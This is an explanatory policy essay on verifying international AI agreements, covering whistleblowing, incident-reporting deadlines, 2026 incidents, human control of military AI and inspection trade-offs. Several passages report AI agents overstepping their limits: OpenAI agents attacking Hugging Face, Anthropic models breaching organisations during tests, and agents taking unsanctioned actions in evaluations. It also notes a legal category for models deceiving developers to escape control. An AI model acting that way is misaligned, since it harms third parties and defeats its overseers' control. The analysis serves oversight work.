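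A whistleblower can reveal a project that nobody has declared. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a breach has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year. By the same formula as for random checks of a log, a project of 400 people has an 87% chance of exposure in that year, but a team of ten has only a 5% chance. In reality, people's decisions to report are not independent. If fear of punishment cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the large project's chance of exposure would fall to 33%. Automation also lowers the chance of exposure, because a company that gives more work to AI agents needs fewer people who could report a breach.

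Events at OpenAI in October show how such fear might arise. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC article, reports that the company dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Employees who believe his account have less reason to talk, whatever the actual cause of the dismissals.

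Legal protection can make employees more likely to report. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated product who discovers a forbidden deployment may have to rely on general employment law.

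Rewards might also help. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, which offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would matter most to people in a secret government programme, because reporting to a foreign power may count as espionage at home. A government can therefore protect insiders at its own companies far more easily than it can recruit them at a rival's. It also has to allow for false tips from people who want money or a visa.

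### Laws on incident reports

Incident-reporting laws make a company tell the authorities about certain events, whether or not an evaluator or employee has come forward. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, break such a duty into four parts: who receives the report, what event triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if nobody files it. They treat a duty as unenforceable in practice if any part is missing. The main American and European rules all set deadlines:

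| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| **New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027)** | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident |
| **EU code of practice, for companies that sign it** | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |

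The code fills a gap in the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to report incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Schwab and colleagues point out that without a fixed deadline, a company can't clearly be late. The Act allows fines for breaching the reporting duty.

A short reporting deadline doesn't help if the event doesn't count as an incident. Most of California's categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers during a security test and injures nobody, the break-in may not fit any of these categories. The EU's category for cybersecurity breaches would fit it better.

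Schwab and colleagues cite research comparing the Californian and European rules, which found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. This gap could matter a great deal for AI agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is right, a regulator who saw all 80 incidents would have had much stronger evidence of a problem than one who saw only the most serious.

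### Prohibitions that nobody has to monitor

Most countries have less regulation than California or the EU. In an August 2026 working paper, Schwab and colleagues mapped laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom. The study excludes the United States and China. Only 22% of the provisions it found are in binding law.

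The study recorded 127 prohibitions on a use, capability or outcome of AI. Of these, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach. Among the rest, more than half leave the regulated party to monitor itself, 30% do not name the monitor, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor. Absolute prohibitions lack a detection mechanism most often, with 27 of 39 having none. Schwab and colleagues explain that these bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing, while conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

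Of 136 provisions on AI evaluation, 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering both. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute is among the most active, but it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of their own. Only three provisions in the sample set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are European, and the third covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no AI provider in these jurisdictions has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

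These counts describe what the rules contain, and Schwab and colleagues did not measure how well anyone detects breaches. A police force may discover a violation without a clause requiring it to look for one. Still, the figures suggest that a treaty between Washington and Beijing could not borrow much from existing national practice. They also mean that if an AI agent attacks a third country's networks, that country may have to wait for an American company to tell it about the attack.

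### How late the news was in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 allow a rough check of how quickly information moved:

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face** | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | The victim |
| **Intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal** | 18 June | Date not established | 10 September, to the Australian government (84 days) | Not established |
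| **Anthropic models breach three organisations in tests** | From April | Date not established | 30 July, by Anthropic (three to four months after the earliest) | Not established |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Medicare dates are less well documented. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Test breaches at Google and Meta are missing because they lack firm dates. Three incidents are too few for a meaningful average, and the sample includes only cases that eventually became public.

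In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. Assuming that each rule covered the event, OpenAI's deadline for reporting it would have been 23 July under New York's 72-hour rule, had that been in force, 25 July under the EU code's five-day limit and 4 August under California's 15-day limit. OpenAI could have met all three deadlines, and the authorities would still have first heard of its role at least nine days after the attack began.

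The Australian delay looks much worse, but the New York and California deadlines run from discovery, so whether the developer would have missed them depends on when it found the intrusion. If it noticed on the day, it took 28 times as long as New York's 72 hours and more than five times as long as California's 15 days. If it found the intrusion on or after 26 August, it would still have been within California's limit when the government learned of it on 10 September, and if it found it on or after 7 September, it would have been within New York's too. The discovery dates are also uncertain in the Anthropic cases, and there the company may have told the victims before it told the public.

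If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when a company discovers it, the company can benefit from not looking for incidents. A law could reduce this problem by also setting a maximum interval between reviews of AI agents' activity. If a developer had to review this activity every week and report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, then within ten days of an incident the authorities would know about it, provided the review caught it. Reviews could still miss incidents, and the Hugging Face investigation suggests that reviewers may have to rely on AI tools that make mistakes.

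Governments can also learn of incidents without waiting for the developer to report them. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten of its own evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. In India, the computer emergency agency, CERT-In, requires organisations that suffer certain cyber incidents to report them within six hours, and its guidelines include AI-assisted exploitation among the incidents to be reported.

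A victim can report an attack quickly but may not be able to identify the attacker. The developer's logs can identify the agent, but only if someone thinks to search them. A government that receives a victim's report could therefore send the times and network addresses to every large developer in its jurisdiction and require each to check its logs. If none finds a match, the government can ask another government about the same times and addresses.

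## Checking that humans control military decisions

The main difficulty with the rule that people must control military decisions made with AI is that nobody can order an army to show its logs to a rival, the way a government can order a company to search its logs. The United States and China have both endorsed some form of the rule, but it governs what happens at a desk or console before a weapon moves. Observers can't tell from a missile in flight whether a person or a program chose its target.

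### What the presidents agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2024) calls the emphasis on human control "a modest but significant entry point" for wider arms control, though she reports that diplomatic progress had stalled because China insisted on preconditions, including American concessions on Taiwan.

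Very few people in either country could order a nuclear strike, so the 2024 agreement covers a narrow set of decisions. It doesn't cover AI's influence on the information those people act on. Guerra gives the example of an early-warning system that mistakes radar reflections from the atmosphere for incoming missiles. A president who retaliated after such a warning would start a nuclear war by mistake, even though a human had made the decision. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would address this problem in the United States by requiring human oversight of the processes that inform a launch as well as those that execute it.

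The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is much broader. Its wording comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it to the broadcaster CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
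- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different rules. The one about "any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of route. The one about "major military actions" would not, but it could cover each large strike within a campaign. The third covers only the launch of an operation, so a general could satisfy it by ordering an attack and leaving every later choice to software.

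China's account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports the same phrase from Xi's earlier talks with Trump in Washington in September. The official Chinese summary includes no specifically military commitment by Xi, so it is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it. A Chinese official could later deny that Xi had accepted any rule about military operations.

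Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what these would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reported that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They still had to decide which actions count as "major" and how much human participation is enough.

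Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration in Shenzhen the same day. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* says it includes a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but lists nothing on AI. That dialogue could include further talks on the 2024 agreement. Trump and Xi could also put the newer understanding in writing when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

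### Three meanings of human involvement

Suppose a commander has an AI system that finds and attacks enemy radars. A person could be involved in its decisions in at least three ways.

The system could propose each target and wait for an officer to approve the attack. Guerra calls systems semi-autonomous if they need an operator's approval for critical decisions, and distinguishes them from AI-assisted systems, which process data to help people reach their own decisions.

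An officer could instead supervise the system, which attacks without approval but stops on command. The officer's control then depends on how quickly they can react compared with how often the system attacks. If the system attacks every five seconds and the officer needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and react, about six more attacks will follow the mistaken one. The officer also needs a working radio link. If the enemy jams it, the system can either halt or carry on, and a rule that requires supervision must specify which.

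Finally, the commander could set the rules beforehand, for example by ordering the system to attack any radar of a given type in a given area for the next six hours. If the two sides agree a ceasefire after four hours, the system may still follow an order that no longer makes sense. Guerra gives Perimeter, Russia's semi-autonomous system for retaliating after an attack, as a nuclear example of authority handed over in advance.

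A human is "involved", as Bessent put it, in all three arrangements. A treaty that accepted only individual approval would be the clearest, but it would prohibit automatic defences against missiles that arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. The two governments might therefore require individual approval for strikes on each other's territory but only supervision for shooting down incoming missiles.

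American military plans make it urgent to define human involvement. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would expand the American military's AI and drone capabilities. If human involvement can mean setting rules in advance, the command could operate highly autonomous weapons and still comply with the Shenzhen understanding, but many of the same weapons might breach it if individual approval is required. Chinese officials have no agreed text from which to learn which reading the United States has adopted.

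### Sixty approvals an hour

Even individual approval can become a formality. Suppose an officer must approve or reject sixty AI target recommendations an hour. The force formally meets the strictest version of the rule, but the officer has an average of one minute for each decision. Properly checking the original images and any civilians nearby takes six minutes, while clicking "approve" without checking takes ten seconds. To keep up, the officer can properly check at most eight recommendations an hour and has to approve the other 52 without checking them.

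Suppose that 5% of the recommendations are wrong, that the officer picks at random which ones to check, and that a proper check catches 90% of errors. The officer then receives an average of three wrong recommendations an hour and approves about 2.6 of them. That leads to about 21 mistaken attacks in an eight-hour shift, each with a human approval on record. If the system sent only ten recommendations an hour, the officer could check them all and would approve a wrong one about once every 20 hours.

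The safer arrangement cuts the number of attacks by more than five-sixths, which an army at war may not accept. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. He expects that without clear rules about which decisions people must make, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on machine recommendations.

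More time would not fully solve the problem because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without questioning it. Guerra cites automation bias and misclassification as the reasons American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. AI systems can also fail in conditions that their training data did not cover, such as unusual weather. The system might then make the same mistake about dozens of targets in a row, and the officer might take that consistency as a sign that its recommendations are right.

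A more substantive rule would limit how many recommendations one officer handles, give the officer access to the underlying evidence, and protect anyone who rejects a recommendation. Armed forces could test whether the rule works by secretly planting wrong recommendations in training sessions. The officer in the example would catch about 12% of them when reviewing 60 recommendations an hour and 90% when reviewing 10. If 20 errors were planted, the officer would catch about two or three at the faster pace and 18 at the slower one, so even a short test would reveal the problem. Armies have their own reason to run such tests, which is to avoid hitting the wrong targets, and they can do so without showing rivals the results.

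### Evidence each side could offer

A rival would want more than an assurance that these tests took place. Five kinds of evidence could help, but most of them would also reveal something of military value:

| | What it could prove | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Published doctrine** | What the armed forces officially require | Where the rules make a force slow to act |
| **Observed exercises** | That a unit can follow the procedure, and how long it takes | Reaction times and the chain of command |
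| **Authorisation hardware** | That an inspected weapon won't fire without a key | The weapon's design, and ways to block the key |
| **Sealed decision logs** | What the record contained before an incident | Targets, sensors and intelligence sources |
| **Speed of an operation** | That nobody approved each action on the spot | The quality of the monitoring party's own sensors |

Published doctrine is the easiest evidence to provide, but it is a weak guide to practice, because a government that planned to ignore the rule would probably publish much the same text as one that planned to follow it. The text can also be too vague to show what kind of human involvement it requires. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could fit all three meanings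 of involvement. Guerra finds that Chinese military writings favour giving AI more autonomous, task-specific roles in supporting decisions, but such writings are not necessarily orders.

A law would be firmer than doctrine because a military department could not quietly rewrite it. Guerra wants Congress to pass the Markey–Lieu bill, which would deny funds to fully autonomous nuclear command systems. She sees this as a way to send China a signal without a concession on Taiwan, and considers such a law essential but insufficient. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI. Congress had passed neither when Frudd wrote in November. A published budget ban would show Chinese observers what American officers must do, but not whether a secret programme complied.

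In an observed exercise, foreign officers could watch a crew receive a recommendation, check it and approve or reject it. This would show that the crew knows the procedure and has the necessary equipment. But the host could easily slow the exercise down, and it would have little reason to show how the crew works when overwhelmed, because that would reveal to a rival how many simultaneous attacks its officers can handle. The visitors could ask to plant some wrong recommendations themselves, which would make the exercise harder to rehearse.

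Authorisation hardware goes further, because it can physically prevent a weapon from firing until the weapon receives a code from a key that a person holds. The United States has used coded locks like this on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. If inspectors could examine the whole design and found no way round the lock, they would have good evidence about that weapon but would know less about the person's role. Software could store the code and send it automatically, or an officer could authorise a hundred attacks by turning a key once at the start of a mission. The lock shows that a person approved each attack only if each one needs a fresh action from someone.

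Guerra's description of nuclear command also explains why governments may resist such locks. Nuclear forces must always be ready for use and must never act in error. A lock makes an accidental launch less likely, but it may let an enemy prevent a deliberate one by killing the key-holders or cutting their communications. A government that fears this has a reason to hand over authority in advance, as with Perimeter. Locks would also be much harder to check on thousands of cheap drones than on a few hundred large missiles, since a crew could change a drone's software after the inspection.

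Sealed decision logs would record each recommendation, the evidence on the officer's screen, and the time and author of the decision. As in a data centre, each side would send the other only hashes of its records, and would open the relevant entries after an incident. Because the number of hashes could show how busy a force was, each side should send a single hash at a fixed time every day. In the example of the overworked officer, an opened log would show dozens of approvals only ten seconds apart. Such logs are the best evidence on the list for detecting when people follow a rule only in form.

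But the hashes prove only that nobody changed the record later. A program could enter false approvals in an officer's name from the start, or a force could leave some attacks out. An army in the field communicates by radio from many places, unlike a data centre, where a gateway can monitor every outgoing cable. Governments would also be reluctant to disclose a log that shows how they found a target. They are most likely to do so after an accident in peacetime, such as a drone firing on a patrol aircraft, when the side responsible badly wants to prove that it did not intend an attack. In a war, both sides would probably keep their logs secret.

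The speed of an operation is the only evidence on the list that a rival can collect without cooperation. If a force responds to a new threat in half a second, no person approved that response. The number of attacks can also indicate whether people had time to check them. Suppose a force attacks 600 targets in an hour and a proper check takes one officer six minutes. Checking every target would take 60 officers working continuously. If the monitoring party believes that only ten were at work, it can infer that at most 100 targets were properly checked.

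A fast response can have an innocent explanation, however. Planners may have approved fixed targets days before, or the force may have more officers than the rival knows about. Humans may also be supervising the system or have set its rules in advance, so a fast response suggests a breach only if the agreement requires a person to approve each decision. A slow response proves even less, because a programmer can add a delay to make an automatic system look human. A fast response is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the answers would be easier to judge if an earlier exercise had established how long an approval normally takes.

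### The value of a pledge that nobody can check

The case for such a pledge rests largely on its effects inside each government. Once a president has publicly accepted the rule, officials who design a new weapon can insist on an approval step, and military lawyers can object to a system without one. A government that secretly intended to break the rule would have to tell many of its own people to ignore it, and some of them might disclose this. Bessent argues that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition". This is partly right, since neither country wants to lose control of its own weapons, but the argument is weaker where a faster decision would win a battle.

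These internal effects depend on publicity, which is a problem for the Shenzhen understanding. An American officer can quote Bessent, but the published accounts of Xi's remarks would give a Chinese officer only the general statement that AI should remain under human control.

A vague statement can still be a useful start. WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* quotes Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the three leaders' nuclear declaration "far from meaningful arms control" but "a reasonable down payment on stability". One could defend the AI understanding in the same way, because it creates an expectation, and a government that appears to violate it will have to explain itself.

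The argument against the pledge is that it may create false confidence. Officials may put off defining "major" actions because the presidents seem to have settled the matter, or may prepare less for an automated attack. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told WFTV that trust is very low, and that neither country has much incentive to restrict its own capabilities if it doubts that the other will do the same. A government with such doubts could keep the approval step but send each officer more recommendations, and its rival would probably not find out.

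The pledge is meant to prevent accidental wars, but believing it could also make an accident more dangerous. Suppose faulty software causes a Chinese drone to sink an American patrol boat. If American officials are convinced that a Chinese officer approves every attack, they will conclude that somebody ordered this one. If they were less sure, they would be more likely to consider a malfunction.

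The pledge still seems worth having, as long as each side's planners treat it as a statement of intent and continue to prepare for errors and automated attacks. Many of the possible improvements require no inspections. The two governments could publish a list of major actions, specify which kind of human involvement each one needs, and say what a weapon must do when it loses contact with its supervisor. They could also work through possible accidents together. Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking, and he wants governments to develop them "before paying a terrible price".

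Shared definitions would matter most just after an unexplained attack, when one government might use the incident channel to ask the other whether a person had approved it. Today, an honest "yes" could mean that an officer examined that target a minute before the strike, or that an officer set the system's rules a week earlier.

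## How much access rivals will grant

Much of the evidence that would reassure a rival would also help it in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency that cheating would probably be detected. But if inspections reveal too much, the monitoring party may gain more by using what it has learned in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. For some technologies, any access sufficient to detect cheating would also reveal too much.

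### The logic of the trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Without an agreement, the first state arms, and the second either tolerates this, arms in turn or goes to war. An agreement saves both sides the costs of arming and war, and the monitoring state can offer the other some of the savings as a reward for compliance.

Let *S* be the most it can offer, *λ* the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, *G* the gain from success and *k* the cost of trying. Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring catches a programme before it succeeds. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the inspected state will comply if

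[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward it expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. If *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1, monitoring must catch at least 39% of attempts when a secret programme has a 10% chance of success per period, and at least 94% when the chance is 20%. An operator can load a forbidden model onto existing chips far faster than a shipyard can build a battleship, so limits on AI deployment need very good monitoring.

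Security concerns limit how much access a state will grant a rival. In the model, the more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a war, so the inspected state refuses any access that would make breaking the agreement worthwhile for its rival. If that limit allows a 60% chance of detecting a violation, the two states can reach an agreement that requires a 39% chance but not one that requires 94%.

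Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could safely accept near-perfect monitoring, so the two would not need to trust each other. Coe and Vaynman also show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

The model assumes that a successful programme becomes public knowledge, since a state gains bargaining power by revealing a new weapon. This fits AI poorly, because a state that has used AI to break into a rival's networks would lose its access by announcing it. If states kept such successes secret, monitoring would have to be better than the formula implies.

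### Palaces, warships and missile factories

Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as proof that he had weapons to hide. An AI agreement that treats refusal of access as a tripwire could lead to the same mistake.

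Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship through years of construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain objected that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state may therefore refuse access because it wants to hide a weakness, and an AI laboratory might similarly want to conceal idle chips or poor security.

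The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that better design can ease the trade-off. The missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks, it proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but American officials judged the remaining risk acceptable.

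Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. That figure indicates how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their evidence is most convincing where records show officials weighing the danger of inspections, as British cabinet papers do. Records of internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain.

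### Data centres with military tenants

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on which other secrets are near what inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. To enforce a ban on making bomb material, inspectors would visit a few large plants that work slowly. To enforce a ban on assembling the material into weapons, they would have to enter many military bases, because a small team could do the work quickly and disguise it as conventional explosives testing. A limit on large training runs resembles the ban on making material, while a limit on deployment is closer to the ban on assembly.

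Daley lists what a monitor of AI data centres might learn by accident: how fast a country can mobilise computing capacity, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. Suppose an American site has 100,000 chips, of which 70,000 serve commercial customers, 20,000 intelligence agencies and 10,000 the armed forces. If the United States opens only the commercial part to inspectors, a forbidden deployment on 5,000 chips could easily run among the 30,000 they can't see. If it opens everything, Chinese inspectors could learn when military demand rises and which building to attack in a war.

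The operator could move the secret work to a separate building before inspections begin. It could then open the rest to inspectors more safely, but the separate building would go unmonitored. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar gap. It provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise because Iran might have found a fully transparent deal too dangerous to accept.

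Inspections would also harm the United States and China in different ways. Coe and Vaynman expect them to do less harm in a country where the press already reports widely and civilian firms run the relevant sites. This fits much of the American AI industry better than the Chinese one, although American firms may have more trade secrets to lose. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may block access before technical limits do. For example, an American company might go to court to keep Chinese inspectors out.

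### Three inspections or seven

Even if two rivals agree on a safe form of access, they still have to decide how much of it is enough. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. Each inspection could help determine whether a suspicious tremor was a nuclear test, but it also gave the inspectors an opportunity to spy. Daley notes that the two countries also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so the number of inspections was not the only obstacle.

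A simple calculation shows how far science could settle the dispute. Suppose that instruments record 50 unexplained tremors a year, that one is a secret nuclear test, and that inspectors choose sites at random:

| | 3 inspections a year | 7 inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| **50 unexplained tremors** | 6% chance of finding the test | 14% |
| **50 tremors a year for five years, with one test each year** | 27% chance of finding at least one | 53% |
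| **Better analysis leaves 10 suspicious tremors** | 30% chance of finding the test | 70% |

Seismologists could reduce the number of suspected nuclear tests, but they could not determine whether a 14% chance of detection would deter the Soviet Union or whether one undetected test would matter.

Daley concludes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification that although instruments have measurable limits and false-alarm rates, politicians decide how much of the remaining doubt is tolerable, and they can exploit it. One dispute was over cavity decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large underground chamber to weaken its seismic signal. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology, the construction work and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be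 to carry out and how much a cheat would lose if discovered.

Coe and Vaynman agree that domestic opposition matters but disagree with Gallagher about its cause. They think this opposition is hard to overcome only because the trade-off stops states from accepting inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the sceptics. The INF talks offer some support for both views. The new sensor reduced a real security risk, as Coe and Vaynman's theory requires. But Soviet leaders also changed their minds because they concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which seems to fit Gallagher's political explanation better.

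Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that previously relied on informal understandings then tend to hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

The parties to an AI agreement would face the same argument over numbers. They would have to agree on the size of undeclared operation that monitoring must detect, the probability of detecting it and the time allowed. A standard might require a 90% chance of finding a 10,000-chip operation within 30 days. An opponent who thinks 5,000 chips are dangerous would then have to argue for a stricter standard instead of calling the whole agreement unverifiable. Daley wants experts to test such objections against threat models agreed beforehand, disclose their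 funding and have their results independently replicated. A panel trusted by all parties would assess the sensitive cases, keep its methods secret and publish its conclusions with their margins of uncertainty.

### How better analysis can make agreement harder

New technology is often expected to let states check more while seeing less, but Daley thinks it can also do the opposite. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size, mainly to give each other warning. He assumes both countries want this, but a country that expects a decisive lead may not.

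A rival can combine even a narrow report with satellite images, job advertisements, publications and power data to learn the pace of secret work. Suppose each laboratory reports only its total chip use every week. After two years, an analyst may notice that use jumps four months before each new model appears, and can then predict the next release. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing capacity is. The rival can also keep the data and analyse it later with better AI.

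A state that fears being spied on through monitoring will provide less data, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state can use this doubt to demand stronger proof. That requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can speed up this cycle, because the inspected state has to assume that its rival will learn as much as it can.

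Daley gives no measurements of how strong the effect would be. Better analysis can also help an agreement, because a monitor that can confirm compliance from a small sample of records can ask for less access. Much depends on who holds the raw data, because an inspected state can't take back what its rival has already copied.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing a monitoring channel that separates the compliance signal from everything else. The inspected party must be able to check what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. A technical body would test the channel by trying to extract secrets from it, both by asking repeated questions and by combining the answers with other data. Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a full AI monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Even a perfect filter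 would not stop intelligence agencies from using other sources.

### Ways to reveal less

The narrowest disclosure is a yes or no. The INF sensor came close to this, and a monitor on an AI cluster could report only whether the cluster had stayed within its limit. But a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal more. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, ten questions would be enough to narrow a chip count between zero and a million to a range of about 1,000. Asking about the same agreed threshold every month reveals much less, so an agreement should fix the questions as well as the form of the answers.

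Someone still needs enough access to judge compliance. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that has full access but reports only whether the inspected state is complying. Both governments would have to believe that it would report a violation and that the other side could not infiltrate it. UNSCOM, the UN body that inspected Iraq, is a discouraging precedent because American intelligence reportedly used it for other purposes. Jointly inspected equipment that checks compliance automatically might reduce the need to trust people.

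Managed access is more flexible. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host can cover sensitive equipment or restrict which rooms inspectors enter, but is expected to make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern by other means. In a data centre, a host might cover the labels that identify military customers but let inspectors count the chips. In Daley's proposed system, a jointly governed technical body would request managed access when its records suggested a violation. This limits the number of visits, but works badly if the suspicious activity can end before inspectors arrive.

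AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. It argues that privacy-preserving tools would be welcome, but that governments with enough political will could manage without them.

Coe and Vaynman's formula shows when that might be true. If both governments came to fear uncontrolled AI enough to double the value of an agreement from 20 to 40, the detection rate needed in the earlier example would fall from 39% to 14%. They would probably tolerate more spying as well. But the United States decided in the 1980s that it could not accept its own proposal for almost unlimited inspections, even though the subject was nuclear missiles. MacCarthy and Schonander want access to American models kept out of the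 present talks. Giving inspectors unrestricted access to a laboratory therefore looks like an option for an emergency rather than a starting point.

### What the IAEA can and can't show

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, has decades of experience gaining access to sensitive places. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of its tools. The agency compares a state's reports with what IAEA inspectors collect and with other sources, including the press and information from other states, so a state trying to deceive it has to make several kinds of evidence agree. It reviews each country's programme roughly once a year.

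The IAEA also keeps states' declarations confidential, which makes them less costly to provide. States can volunteer more than their agreements require, such as details of shipping routes or monthly reports where the rules ask for annual ones. Krawec suggests AI versions of three tools:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's rating of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Database of open sources** | A public collection of news, research, company statements and shipping data | High, because nobody has to grant access |
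| **Voluntary reports** | Companies publish more about compute use, incidents and safety tests | Medium, because companies must be willing |
| **Inventory of nuclear material** | Operators confidentially list every chip and its supporting equipment | Low, because a central body would need power to demand the list |

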